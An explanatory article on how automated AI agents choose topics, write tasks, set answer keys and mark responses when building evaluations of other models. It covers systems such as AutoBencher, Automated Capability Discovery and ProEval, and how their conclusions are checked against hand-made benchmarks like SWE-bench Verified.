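# Automated agents that design evaluations of AI models, and how their conclusions are checked against hand-made benchmarks

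## What does an automated evaluator do, and what is it checked against?

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI model an input and marks its response. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tests, which lets people compare models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and describes new benchmarks as appearing and being solved at a regular pace. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model.

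Until recently, people did nearly all the work behind those scores. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, write files and act on the results, can now do much of it. An automated evaluator is an AI agent that chooses what to test in another model (the subject model), builds and runs the tests, and reports a result. That result may be wrong, so people usually check it against a hand-made benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with answers that people wrote, selected or screened.

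### Six steps, with date arithmetic as the example

Testing whether a model can do date arithmetic, for example, takes six steps: choosing the question, writing the tasks, setting the answer key, running the model on the tasks, marking its responses, and drawing a conclusion.

A topic such as date arithmetic still has to be turned into a specific question. A person would decide whether to test adding days, counting working days or converting time zones, probably with some use in mind, such as a scheduling assistant. An agent can also choose, by proposing topics and looking for ones where the subject model does unexpectedly badly. People still seem to add a good deal at this step. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks with varying amounts of human direction and tested Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build them. Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of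 100 on a benchmark the agent devised alone, which leaves almost nothing to measure. On a benchmark about rebuttals in peer review, it scored 83.1 when a person had given the agent one sentence of direction, and 65.9 when the person had written a detailed specification and picked the source documents. On a second topic, the same increase in direction lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4. Each benchmark had ten tasks, so the sizes of these gaps are rough.

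A task is one test question with whatever files or environment it needs. For example, a task might ask what date falls 45 days after 20 January 2024. The answer is 5 March, because 2024 was a leap year, and a model that overlooks 29 February will answer 6 March. A person writes such tasks one by one, while an agent can write a short program that produces thousands, including as many leap-year cases as needed. Both people and agents can write bad tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* proposes that two experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a response passes. The question "What date is one month after 31 January?" fails this standard because it has no agreed answer.

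The answer key is the answer or reference solution that the evaluator treats as correct. For a question about dates, a person would consult a calendar, while an agent can run a date library. This is safer than having a language model supply the date from memory, since the key might then contain the mistake that the test is meant to catch. Where many responses could be right, as in programming, the key is often a complete working solution. Anthropic recommends one for every task, because it proves that the task is solvable and that the marking works. Li and colleagues made this check mandatory. Their software ran the agent's own solution through the marking code and sent the benchmark back for repair if the solution scored below 0.9.

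Running the subject model is mostly mechanical, but the result depends on how repeated attempts are scored and which tools the model can use. Responses vary between attempts, so evaluators often run each task several times. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so evaluators have to make clear which figure they are reporting. Tools can change what a task measures. Date arithmetic, for example, is a different test for a model that can run code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on one programming benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software that surrounded it.

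A verifier or a judge then marks the responses. A verifier is code that marks a response, for example by exact match or by running tests. It is fast, cheap to run and repeatable, but a verifier that matches only "2024-03-05" will reject "5 March 2024". A judge is a language model that marks a response or rates a task. It can accept both date formats and can mark an essay, but its verdicts may change from run to run, and somebody has to calibrate them against human marks. An agent can write the verifier and also act as the judge, so one system may choose the question, write the answer key and mark the responses without anyone else reviewing any of it.

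Last, someone reads the marks and the records of the attempts and states what they mean. An agent can do this too, and will readily write a sentence such as "the model scores 71% and fails on leap years".

### How people build a benchmark

People who build benchmarks by hand go through the same steps as an automated evaluator, usually several times. They choose which ability to measure, find source material, work out how to turn it into tasks and grade the responses, try the result on models, and fix what broke. This can involve a lot of checking, as it did for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks.

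Its parent, SWE-bench, came out in 2023. Each task begins with a resolved issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The subject model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The verifier is a set of unit tests, small programs that check the behaviour of other programs, which the model never sees. Tests that fail before the original fix and pass after it establish whether the model solved the issue. The rest pass both before and after the fix, and catch changes that break something else.

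Programmers wrote the issues and the tests for each other, not to evaluate AI models, so a test may require something that the issue doesn't mention. For example, one task in the original set required a warning message with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a later discussion.

OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test the recruits. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and, separately, on how far the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the harshest of the three ratings on each question and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3 on either. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and it thought this filter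 was probably overzealous. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as it could that would take a developer more than an hour and picking the rest at random.

"Hand-made" benchmarks vary in how much of the work people do. At one end, experts write every task. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) is closer to this end, recommending that domain experts write or specify the tasks and that the difficulty be near the limit of the best models. SWE-bench Verified is towards the other end, where people mainly remove tasks.

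### Four kinds of conclusion

An evaluation can produce a score, a ranking of models, a description of a specific weakness or a general claim about a capability. Each of these results needs its own check, because evidence for one may not support another.

The model's score of 71% on the date tasks is valid if the tasks, the answer key and the marking are sound, which can be checked by inspecting them. Errors in any of these can change the score a lot. The best freely available agent software running GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the screened version. Part of the rise came from a shift towards easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

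If bad answer keys lower every model's score by the same ten points, the ranking stays the same. But a ranking can be wrong even when the scores look reasonable, because neighbouring models score so close together. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbours among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. A hand-made benchmark is most directly useful for checking rankings. Its order of models serves as the reference, and one can count how often the generated test puts two models in the same order. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), an agent builds a compact test while looking at some models' results on an expensive benchmark, and the check then includes held-out models whose results the agent never had. Hu's finding limits what any such comparison can establish about the top models, because the reference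 ranking there may itself be mostly noise.

An automated evaluator may report a named weakness, such as "the model fails on intervals that cross 29 February". A hand-made benchmark can seldom confirm or refute such a claim, because few benchmarks have more than a handful of tasks on so narrow a topic. The better check is to give the model new tasks with intervals that cross 29 February, take the correct answers from an independent source, and compare the results with those on tasks that differ only in leaving out the leap day. New tasks are needed because an evaluator that searches hundreds of topics will find some where the model did badly by chance.

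General claims are the hardest to check. Fifty sums with calendar dates are far from enough to show that a model cannot reason about time. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks it into parts that can be examined. Content validity concerns coverage, and date sums leave out time zones, durations and the order of events in a story. Criterion validity concerns whether scores correlate with an outside measure of the ability, such as how often a scheduling assistant books the right day. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of benchmarks, relays the argument that poor construct validity does the most harm when a benchmark is presented as measuring general capabilities. Agreement between a generated test and a hand-made one is weak evidence for general claims, because both tests may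 cover the same easy part of the ability.

### Why people want to automate the work

The most obvious reason to automate evaluation design is the labour it takes by hand. Screening SWE-bench alone took about 5,100 labels from trained developers. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) observe that researchers reuse old benchmarks for long periods because finding cases, setting up software and confirming expected outcomes take so much work. Their agents found and built programming tasks for an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes each, and 180 of the 198 finished tasks met all the criteria. A general-purpose coding agent given the same specifications delivered 200 tasks, but only 10 met the criteria, so the savings from automation depend on how many of the tasks are usable.

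Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that most models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks with an index, S = exp(−R²). R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation (S of at least 0.7).

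However, the number of benchmarks classed as saturated depends on a setting. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n. If a benchmark had 500 tasks, with the best model at 81% and the fifth at 78%, S would be about 0.94 under their rule, which is very high saturation. If all 500 tasks counted, S would be about 0.25, which they would class as low. In their own sensitivity test, changing this setting hardly affects the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same class. The conclusion that saturation is common seems safe, but the figure of "nearly half" is less certain than it looks.

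OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI stopped publishing results on it, citing flawed tests and models that had seen solutions in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scores on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit. Producing benchmarks faster would help replace those that are retired, but it is less clear whether generated tests stay useful for long. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, while the fully synthetic ones were too new to judge.

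The remaining reason is that a benchmark contains only what its makers thought to include. It was mostly users playing with chatbots who discovered that capable models could miscount the letter r in "strawberry". In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) wanted a model to do this kind of exploration systematically, and got new tasks for roughly ten cents each.

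### From model-written questions to whole test environments

Researchers first automated the writing of tasks. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large sets of test questions, many of them yes-or-no questions about the views and preferences a model expresses. People still decided what each set should test, and crowdworkers checked the questions' quality.

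In 2024 and 2025, researchers also automated the choice of question. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treated choosing a topic as an optimisation problem and found gaps in Gemini-Pro's knowledge as specific as the Permian Extinction and Fordism. Automated Capability Discovery dropped the fixed objective and let a model keep proposing tasks that seemed interestingly new. Both mainly used questions that the model being tested could answer in text.

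By 2026 coding agents were building executable tasks. In BenchMeUp, a researcher writes a specification, such as real bugs from popular Java projects, each with a test that exposes the bug. A language model turns this into explicit rules ("popular" became at least 100 stars on GitHub) and a construction plan. Some agents then search for candidates while others build each one into a working environment, and the system reruns their scripts on a clean machine to check the result. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) draws on a team's own history of code changes. Its agent tests models whose relative strength is already known, and accepts a benchmark only if clearly stronger models pass more tasks than weaker ones. The agent that Li and colleagues studied in *Aligning Autoresearch* can do all of the first three steps, including setting the rules for partial credit.

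Agents have also started to check hand-made benchmarks. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, investigator agents ran the tests and read the project code, while five engineers separately reviewed each suspect task. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, compared with 200 in the agents' review.

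## How does an automated evaluator decide what to test?

Even a narrow subject such as date arithmetic has more possible questions than anyone could run, so an automated evaluator has to choose among them. Researchers have mostly tried three approaches: searching for topics that score well on a formula, proposing tasks that look new, and testing a few abilities to estimate the rest. Many of the published experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. The procedures still apply to current models, but the specific weaknesses found in those older models may not.

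### Searching for topics with a formula

To search for a good topic, software needs a definition of "good". AutoBencher, the system that Li and colleagues built around GPT-4, uses four properties when it tests knowledge, mathematics or languages. The topic must be important, and the questions on it should be hard, should separate the models, and should reveal something that existing benchmarks do not. Importance is a yes-or-no condition. The other three are numbers, which the system calculates from the accuracies of a group of existing models:

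- Difficulty = 1 − the accuracy of the best model.
- Separability = the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy.
- Novelty = 1 − the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and the accuracies that existing benchmarks predict.

The predictions come from a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the models' scores on existing benchmarks that best fits their scores on the new questions.

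AutoBencher gives a test a high novelty score when existing benchmarks fail to predict how it ranks the models, whether or not anyone has asked similar questions before. It therefore searches for disagreement with hand-made benchmarks, so a low rank correlation with them means that the search worked, not that the test is bad. But wrong answer keys and small samples also make rankings unpredictable, which raises the novelty score just as a real weakness in a model does.

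Suppose four models have known scores on an existing benchmark, and an agent writes questions on two new topics:

| Model | Existing benchmark | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 62% | 62% |
| B | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 48% | 55% |
| D | 60% | 30% | 48% |

Both topics have a best score of 62%, which gives a difficulty of 0.38, and an average distance from the mean of 9.75 points, which gives a separability of 0.0975. Topic 1 keeps the usual order, so its novelty is 0. On topic 2, model B drops from second place to last, which lowers Spearman's rank correlation to 0.4 and raises novelty to 0.6. AutoBencher adds novelty, difficulty and ten times separability, with the factor of ten bringing the terms to similar sizes. Topic 1 gets about 1.36 and topic 2 about 1.96, so the system would pick topic 2. Even an exact reversal of the usual order would have a novelty of 0 here,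 because a regression with a negative weight predicts it perfectly.

In each round of the search, GPT-4 proposes five topics. To check that knowledge topics are important, the software drops any whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views; for mathematics, the researchers judged importance themselves. GPT-4 then writes 50 questions on each remaining topic, and one of the models being tested answers them. The next request to GPT-4 lists every topic so far with that model's accuracy. If the model got 90% on events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, the lower score is a reason for GPT-4 to propose more topics like the history of science. After eight rounds, the system runs all the models, calculates the full score for each topic, and writes a larger set of questions about the topic with the best score. A run costs about $15, and most of the tokens are used to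 write questions.

Novelty and separability count only at the end, because measuring them requires answers from every model. The search uses only one model, so it may never find a topic that is easy for that model but changes how the others rank.

A model that writes questions from memory may get the answer key wrong, and it can't write questions harder than it can answer. Li and colleagues therefore give GPT-4 material that the tested models don't see. For knowledge questions, GPT-4 gets a set of Wikipedia articles and has to write questions that make sense without the article but have their answer in it. For mathematics, GPT-4 writes Python code along with each question, and the code's output becomes the answer key. The tested model has to answer without running code. For questions in other languages, GPT-4 writes the question in English, where models tend to reason better, and a model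 then translates both the question and the answer.

Crowdworkers who checked AutoBencher's questions found an error rate of about 5% overall, with 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. The extra material AutoBencher uses to write questions probably also makes them harder. ChatGPT scored over 97% on questions from LM-Examiner, an earlier system that wrote questions without such material, and only about 60% on AutoBencher's. AutoBencher also picks hard topics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the material.

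AutoBencher's questions mostly scored higher than hand-made benchmarks on the qualities its formula rewards. Its history questions were compared with those in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The best model's error rate was 10.3% on the MMLU questions and 44.0% on AutoBencher's, and novelty was 0.05 for MMLU and 0.39 for AutoBencher. Without feedback from earlier rounds, AutoBencher's figures were 25.7% and 0.24, so the feedback seems to help. Some of the extra difficulty may come from the format, since a model can guess at a multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues' own figures include two exceptions to their claim that the gains hold in every domain. The best model got 60.6% of the hand-made multilingual questions wrong and only 11.3% of AutoBencher's, and the hand-made mathematics questions separated the models better.

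Claims about specific weaknesses need more careful reading. Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on hand-made economics questions but fell to 16 on questions about Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production, while the small open model OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8 to 2. One question asks what major advantage Fordism brought to industrial production, and the expected answer is a reduction in manpower. Cheaper goods would also be a reasonable answer, so some of the change in rank may depend on how such replies were marked. One mathematics topic was the probability of two dependent events, but both published sample questions are about independent events, such as rolling a 1 and then getting tails on a coin. A low score on questions like these would be poor evidence of a weakness with dependent events.

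### Proposing tasks that look new

Automated Capability Discovery, a system built by Lu and colleagues, keeps an archive of task families and tries to add families that differ from those already there, without a formula to maximise. A task family is a short Python program containing a description of the ability under test, specific tasks, instructions for the subject model and a way of scoring the response. The archive starts with trivial families. In one, the model has to repeat a greeting exactly, and the program compares the two strings.

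One round of the loop, which Lu and colleagues call a generation, has four steps:

1. The software shows a random sample of the archive to a proposing model.
2. The proposing model writes a new task family, looks for errors in its own code, and makes the tasks harder or easier depending on how easily the subject model solves them.
3. The software finds the most similar families in the archive using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The proposing model compares the new family with these and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
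4. The subject model attempts the tasks several times. The archive records what it consistently solves as a capability and what it consistently fails as a failure mode.

The filter needs both embeddings and a language model. Embeddings alone might treat adding 45 days to a date, adding 60 days to a date and finding the weekday of a date as near-copies, because their descriptions are similar. A language model can separate the weekday task, which requires a different skill, from the other two.

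In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both the proposing model and the subject model. In 5,000 generations the system kept 1,330 tasks, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups, including puzzles, code, legal interpretation and creative writing. Around 20% of new proposals were still passing the filter at the end, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the search hadn't exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. It could also mean that GPT-4o accepted its own proposals too easily. Runs with different random seeds gave similar collections, but this would also happen if the proposing model tended to produce the same kinds of task every time.

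Some of the findings are ones a curious user might make. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it left "dog" in. Other findings are less convincing. Lu and colleagues present one task as a surprising success in spatial reasoning. It describes a solid with a square base 4 units wide and a triangular top 3 units high. From the side, the solid looks like a rectangle with a triangle on top and is 5 units tall, which suggests a block 2 units high with a pointed top. GPT-4o answered that the solid was a square pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, and did not explain the other 2 units.

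Lu and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how often the system gets tasks and marks wrong. Participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also marked GPT-4o's responses, and the automatic marks agreed with theirs with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of automatically passed responses that people also passed) and recall (the share of responses people passed that the automatic marking also passed). It equals 1 when the marks fully agree.

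An F1 of 0.86 is good, but it doesn't show how reliable the reported failures are, because the formula ignores responses that both people and the automatic marking rejected. Suppose people pass 80 of 100 responses, and the automatic marking passes 70 of those 80 and 12 of the 20 that people reject. F1 is then about 0.86, but people passed 10 of the 18 responses that the automatic marking failed, so more than half of the reported failures are false. The real figures may be much better. The survey found that the automatic marking passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones, and that agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. The participants may have misjudged some of those tasks too.

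Because the tasks adapt to the subject model, two searches don't give comparable scores. When Lu and colleagues ran a new search with the much weaker Llama 3 8B as the subject, they got 1,395 tasks suited to it. To compare the two models directly, they gave Llama the 1,330 tasks from the GPT-4o search. Llama did worse than GPT-4o almost everywhere, although the gap was narrower in creative writing. This comparison isn't neutral either, because the difficulty of the tasks had been adjusted to GPT-4o.

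A successor, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, April 2026), used a similar loop to develop models and tasks together. The system merges existing language models into new ones and tests them on generated tasks. It makes a task harder, makes it easier or proposes a variant according to the current models' average pass rate. A judge then compares each new task with the three most similar ones in the archive, and the proposing model has to try its own task, which exposes errors in the scoring code. The system also removes any task that no model solved. This is an easy way to remove broken tasks, but it also removes valid tasks that are too hard for all the models.

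Dai and colleagues used the generated tasks to select groups of models with complementary abilities, then measured each group's coverage on hand-made benchmarks, which is the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. Groups of eight averaged 2.04% better coverage than a single general model given eight attempts. Most of this came from one model family, which gained 7.04%. Two others gained 0.61% and 1.54%, and the fourth lost 1.04%. This is weak evidence that the generated tasks measure abilities that matter on hand-made benchmarks, especially since merging the models may have helped by itself.

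### Testing a few abilities and estimating the rest

An evaluator's goal may be to describe a whole domain fairly rather than list surprises, but testing everything may be impractical. The evaluator can then use active learning, a machine learning technique that selects each test by how much its result would reduce uncertainty about the rest of the domain.

The evaluator first splits the domain into capabilities, for example by having a language model list broad areas and then specific abilities within each. It then places the capabilities on a map (a latent space) so that similar ones lie close together, often by turning each description into an embedding and compressing the embeddings into two dimensions. After testing a couple of capabilities, the evaluator fits a function that predicts a capability's score from its position on the map. This function is often a Gaussian process, which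 gives both an estimated score and an uncertainty for every capability. The uncertainty grows with distance from the tested capabilities. The evaluator next tests whichever capability would reduce the total uncertainty most, updates the function, and repeats until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

A hypothetical example has five capabilities in calendar reasoning. Adding days to a date, counting the days between two dates and counting working days lie in a row on the map, in that order. Converting time zones and handling daylight saving time lie next to each other, far from the rest. Before any testing, the function predicts a score of 70 on each capability, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The example assumes that the correlation between scores is 0.8 for neighbouring capabilities, 0.64 for the two ends of the row and zero between the two groups. To keep the arithmetic simple,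 it also assumes that a test measures the score exactly.

Testing one capability reduces the variance of another by a fraction equal to the square of their correlation. Testing counting days removes all of that capability's variance and 64% of each neighbour's, a total equal to the variance of 2.28 capabilities. Testing either end of the row would remove 2.05, and testing either time-zone capability would remove 1.64. The evaluator therefore starts with counting days, and the subject model scores 90. The estimate for each neighbour becomes 70 + 0.8 × (90 − 70) = 86, and its standard deviation falls from 20 to 20 × √(1 − 0.64) = 12.

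The row now has little variance left to remove, so the next test comes from the other group. The model scores 40 on converting time zones, and the estimate for daylight saving drops to 70 + 0.8 × (40 − 70) = 46. Two tests have removed 78% of the total variance. If the evaluator stopped here, it might be in this position:

| Capability | Tested? | Estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding days to a date | No | 86 | 92 |
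| Counting days between dates | Yes | 90 | 90 |
| Counting working days | No | 86 | 55 |
| Converting time zones | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| Handling daylight saving | No | 46 | 45 |
| Average | | 69.6 | 64.4 |

The estimates for daylight saving and adding days are good. But this model often fails to skip weekends, so the estimate for working days is 31 points too high and the average is about 5 points too high. The map places working days near the other kinds of day counting because their descriptions are alike, and neither test could have shown that the model does worse on working days. Because the map and correlations are fixed, the evaluator ignores the scores so far when it chooses the next test, so a surprisingly bad result won't lead it to look more closely at nearby capabilities.

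One remedy is to replace similar descriptions with evidence about which questions models tend to fail together. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies active selection to the individual questions of a benchmark, using correlations from other models' past scores. If the models that failed question 12 mostly failed question 40 too, a new model's failure on question 12 lowers its expected score on question 40. The system picks the questions that most reduce the uncertainty of the overall score. Its estimate often came within 1% of the full benchmark score after 1 to 27 questions, and it needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods. Since the choices don't depend on the answers, it can select a batch in advance and run the questions in parallel.

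A single question may be enough because most of the information presumably comes from the earlier models. If they averaged 85% and the new model resembles them, 85% is already a good guess. An estimate like this can be accurate even though it is based on very little evidence about the new model.

Because the system relies on earlier models, it can underestimate a new one. If every earlier model failed a question, the question's variance in the formula is zero. The system then predicts failure with certainty, the formula gives no reason to select the question, and the prediction stays the same however the new model does elsewhere. If 10% of a benchmark's questions were like this and a new model solved them all, the estimate would be ten points too low even if every other prediction were right. Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the new model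 comes from the same statistical population as the old ones. Their system also gives no estimate when fewer than three earlier models behave like the new one. This is sensible, but it excludes models that are unlike their predecessors, which may be the ones people most want to evaluate.

New questions have no past scores, so ProEval has to rely on embeddings of their text, tuned with past results on other questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, published in *Nature*, instead predicts results on new tasks by describing both tasks and models on the same scales of ability, such as reasoning and domain knowledge. Counting working days could then be rated differently on these scales from other day-counting tasks with similar wording if it required more knowledge of weekends and holidays.

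ProEval uses a different rule to find failures. It favours questions where the predicted severity plus a multiple of the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so it tries both questions that look hard and questions it has little information about. It then gives the hard ones to a language model as examples for writing new questions. The language model picks a topic first so that the new questions don't all repeat one kind of failure. Huang and colleagues found failures two to five times as often this way as with other methods that use language models to generate questions.

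### What each method tends to miss

Each of these methods suits a different purpose and can fail badly when used for the others. Active selection is best for estimating a model's score across a domain, open-ended search for finding weaknesses that nobody thought of, and AutoBencher for finding topics on which the existing rankings are misleading.

AutoBencher is poor at finding weaknesses that all models share. If every model failed every question on a topic, difficulty would be 1, but separability would be 0 and novelty could not be calculated because the models could not be ranked. The total would be about 1.0, below the average of 1.25 for its history questions (0.39 + 0.44 + 10 × 0.042). Automated Capability Discovery would keep the same topic as a failure mode. AutoBencher's importance check also excludes subjects that few people look up. A rule about part-time workers' hours might matter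 a great deal for a scheduling assistant, even if no Wikipedia article on it has been read by half a million people.

Open-ended search doesn't show how common a weakness is. GPT-4o's pass rate on the 1,330 tasks depends on which tasks GPT-4o itself proposed as interesting, and these may be quite different from what users want. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed the tasks instead, they were more abstract and interdisciplinary, so the pass rate could change even with the same subject model. The experiments also covered only single-turn text tasks, so they could not find weaknesses that appear when a model uses tools or works through many steps.

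Active selection can only test capabilities on the list it is given. If nobody listed leap years, the evaluator could report a very precise score for calendar reasoning that ignores them, because its uncertainty covers only the listed capabilities. An evaluator could reduce this problem by using open-ended search to extend the list before measuring with active selection. It would still need fresh questions to confirm any weakness the search found.

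## How does it build a test whose marks can be trusted?

An automated evaluator needs a correct answer for every task it writes, including tasks it may be unable to solve. It therefore has to get the answer without relying on its own ability to solve the task. Otherwise its answer may be wrong, and a subject model that responds correctly will lose marks. It also has to mark responses accurately, because a correct answer key is of little use if the evaluator misreads the responses.

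### Getting an answer key without solving the task

Many problems are much easier to make than to solve. For example, an evaluator can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the product. It already has the answer because it chose the primes, and it can check a response by multiplying the factors given.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to build Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks in which a model has to prove a claim to a verifier. An agent searches the literature for hard problems with special cases that can be solved quickly. It then writes a generator for such cases, a reference solution that exploits their special structure, and a verifier. The model being tested gets the problem but isn't told about the structure.

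In some of these tasks, the verifier creates the answer during the test. Suppose the subject model has to show that two networks differ in more than the labels on their points. The verifier secretly picks one network and shuffles its labels, and the model has to identify which one it was. A capable model can always do this unless the networks differ only in their labels, in which case it has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is about 1 in 8 million. The verifier can mark each answer against its own pick, without comparing the networks.

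Before accepting a task, the agent checks that the verifier passes the reference solution and rejects some invalid proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, must solve the task within ten minutes when given the hidden structure and the reference solution, and at least one weaker model must fail without them. People then review the task. The results suggest that a task with a known answer can still be hard. Over three runs, Sol solved an average of 62 of the 100 tasks, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra solved an average of 41. However, the benchmark excludes tasks that Sol can't solve even with help, so it may miss the hardest valid ones.

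An evaluator can also simulate data with a known answer built in. To test whether a model can estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, for example, it could write a program in which the drug raises a recovery score by 5 points and severe illness lowers it by 20. Half the patients are severely ill, and doctors give the drug to 80% of them but to only 20% of the others. In the simulated records, treated patients score 7 points lower on average than untreated ones, so a model that just compares the two groups will conclude that the drug does harm. The correct answer is 5, the effect written into the program. But the task would be unfair if the records left out how ill each patient was, since nobody could then recover the right figure. The verifier also has to accept a range of answers, because random variation in the data will move even the best estimate away from exactly 5.

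For programming tasks, running the code can show whether an answer is correct. In the bug-repair tasks that Bouzenia and Pradel's agents built, a test has to fail on the buggy program, pass on the fixed one and fail again when the fix is removed. The scripts also have to reject an empty patch. When the scripts were rerun on a clean machine, 108 of the 198 tasks failed at least once before the agents repaired them, most often because a build relied on files left over from earlier work.

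These checks don't cover every response. When Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 tasks by hand, they found six in which the command that combines the separate checks missed special cases. For example, it accepted a patch that marked the test as skipped, because a skipped test doesn't fail. Two other tasks had incorrect problem descriptions, which the agent had written itself instead of copying the originals. Running the code could not reveal this error because the tests themselves were fine.

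Code can also run without crashing and still give wrong answers. *RePro* (2026) reports this problem in VarBench, a method that varies the numbers in existing problems and writes a program to solve each new version. Some of the programs did crash, but that is easy to notice. Some of the new problems also broke an unstated condition of the original, as would happen if a question about sharing 12 apples equally among 4 children were changed to 13 apples.

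The answer key can also come from a document that the subject model isn't given. AutoBencher, for example, uses Wikipedia articles. An evaluator could take an article about a bridge, ask who designed it, and copy the answer from the text. The key is as reliable as the article, but the question has to make sense without it. If the article covers one closure of a bridge that has closed three times, "How long did the repairs take?" is ambiguous without the article.

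### Why a vote among models is a weak answer key

If none of these methods applies, an evaluator might ask several models and use the most common answer as the answer key. This is less reliable because models don't make their mistakes independently.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by voting. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates how many independent votes the panel was worth with this formula:

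n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar models to the panel can't raise this figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, but even then 29 of the answers were wrong. Some of those 29 may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as correct.

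*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An evaluator who used the vote as the answer key would have given a perfect model only 84.3%, and 100% to a model that always agreed with the majority, mistakes included. Such a key works worst for evaluating models that are better than the voters, which people often want to do.

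Choosing more accurate models as voters may not help much. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In the approve-or-reject tasks of *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the median correlation between repeated answers from the same model was 1.00, and voting over three of them improved results almost not at all.

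Agreement is still some evidence that a verdict is right. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the pairs on which it was unanimous, compared with 72.0% overall, so an evaluator could use disagreement to decide which answers people should check first.

### How BenchAgents divides the work

Many useful tasks have more than one right answer, such as finding a time for a meeting. Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024), in *BenchAgents*, built tests of this kind with four agents, all running on GPT-4o:

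- The planning agent lists what can vary between tasks, such as the number of participants, and which conditions a solution may have to meet, such as the length of the meeting.
- The generation agent writes code that samples from these options and turns each combination into a task.
- The verification agent checks that each task is clear, includes all its conditions, matches the underlying data and has a solution.
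- The evaluation agent writes the code or the judge's instructions for marking a response against each condition.

Suppose the only times three people are all free are 15:00 to 16:00 on Monday and 11:00 to 12:00 on Tuesday. They could hold a one-hour meeting at either time, but neither works if they also need 15 free minutes before and after it. Code can work this out by comparing the calendars, so no language model has to solve the task. The code can then mark any proposed time by checking each condition.

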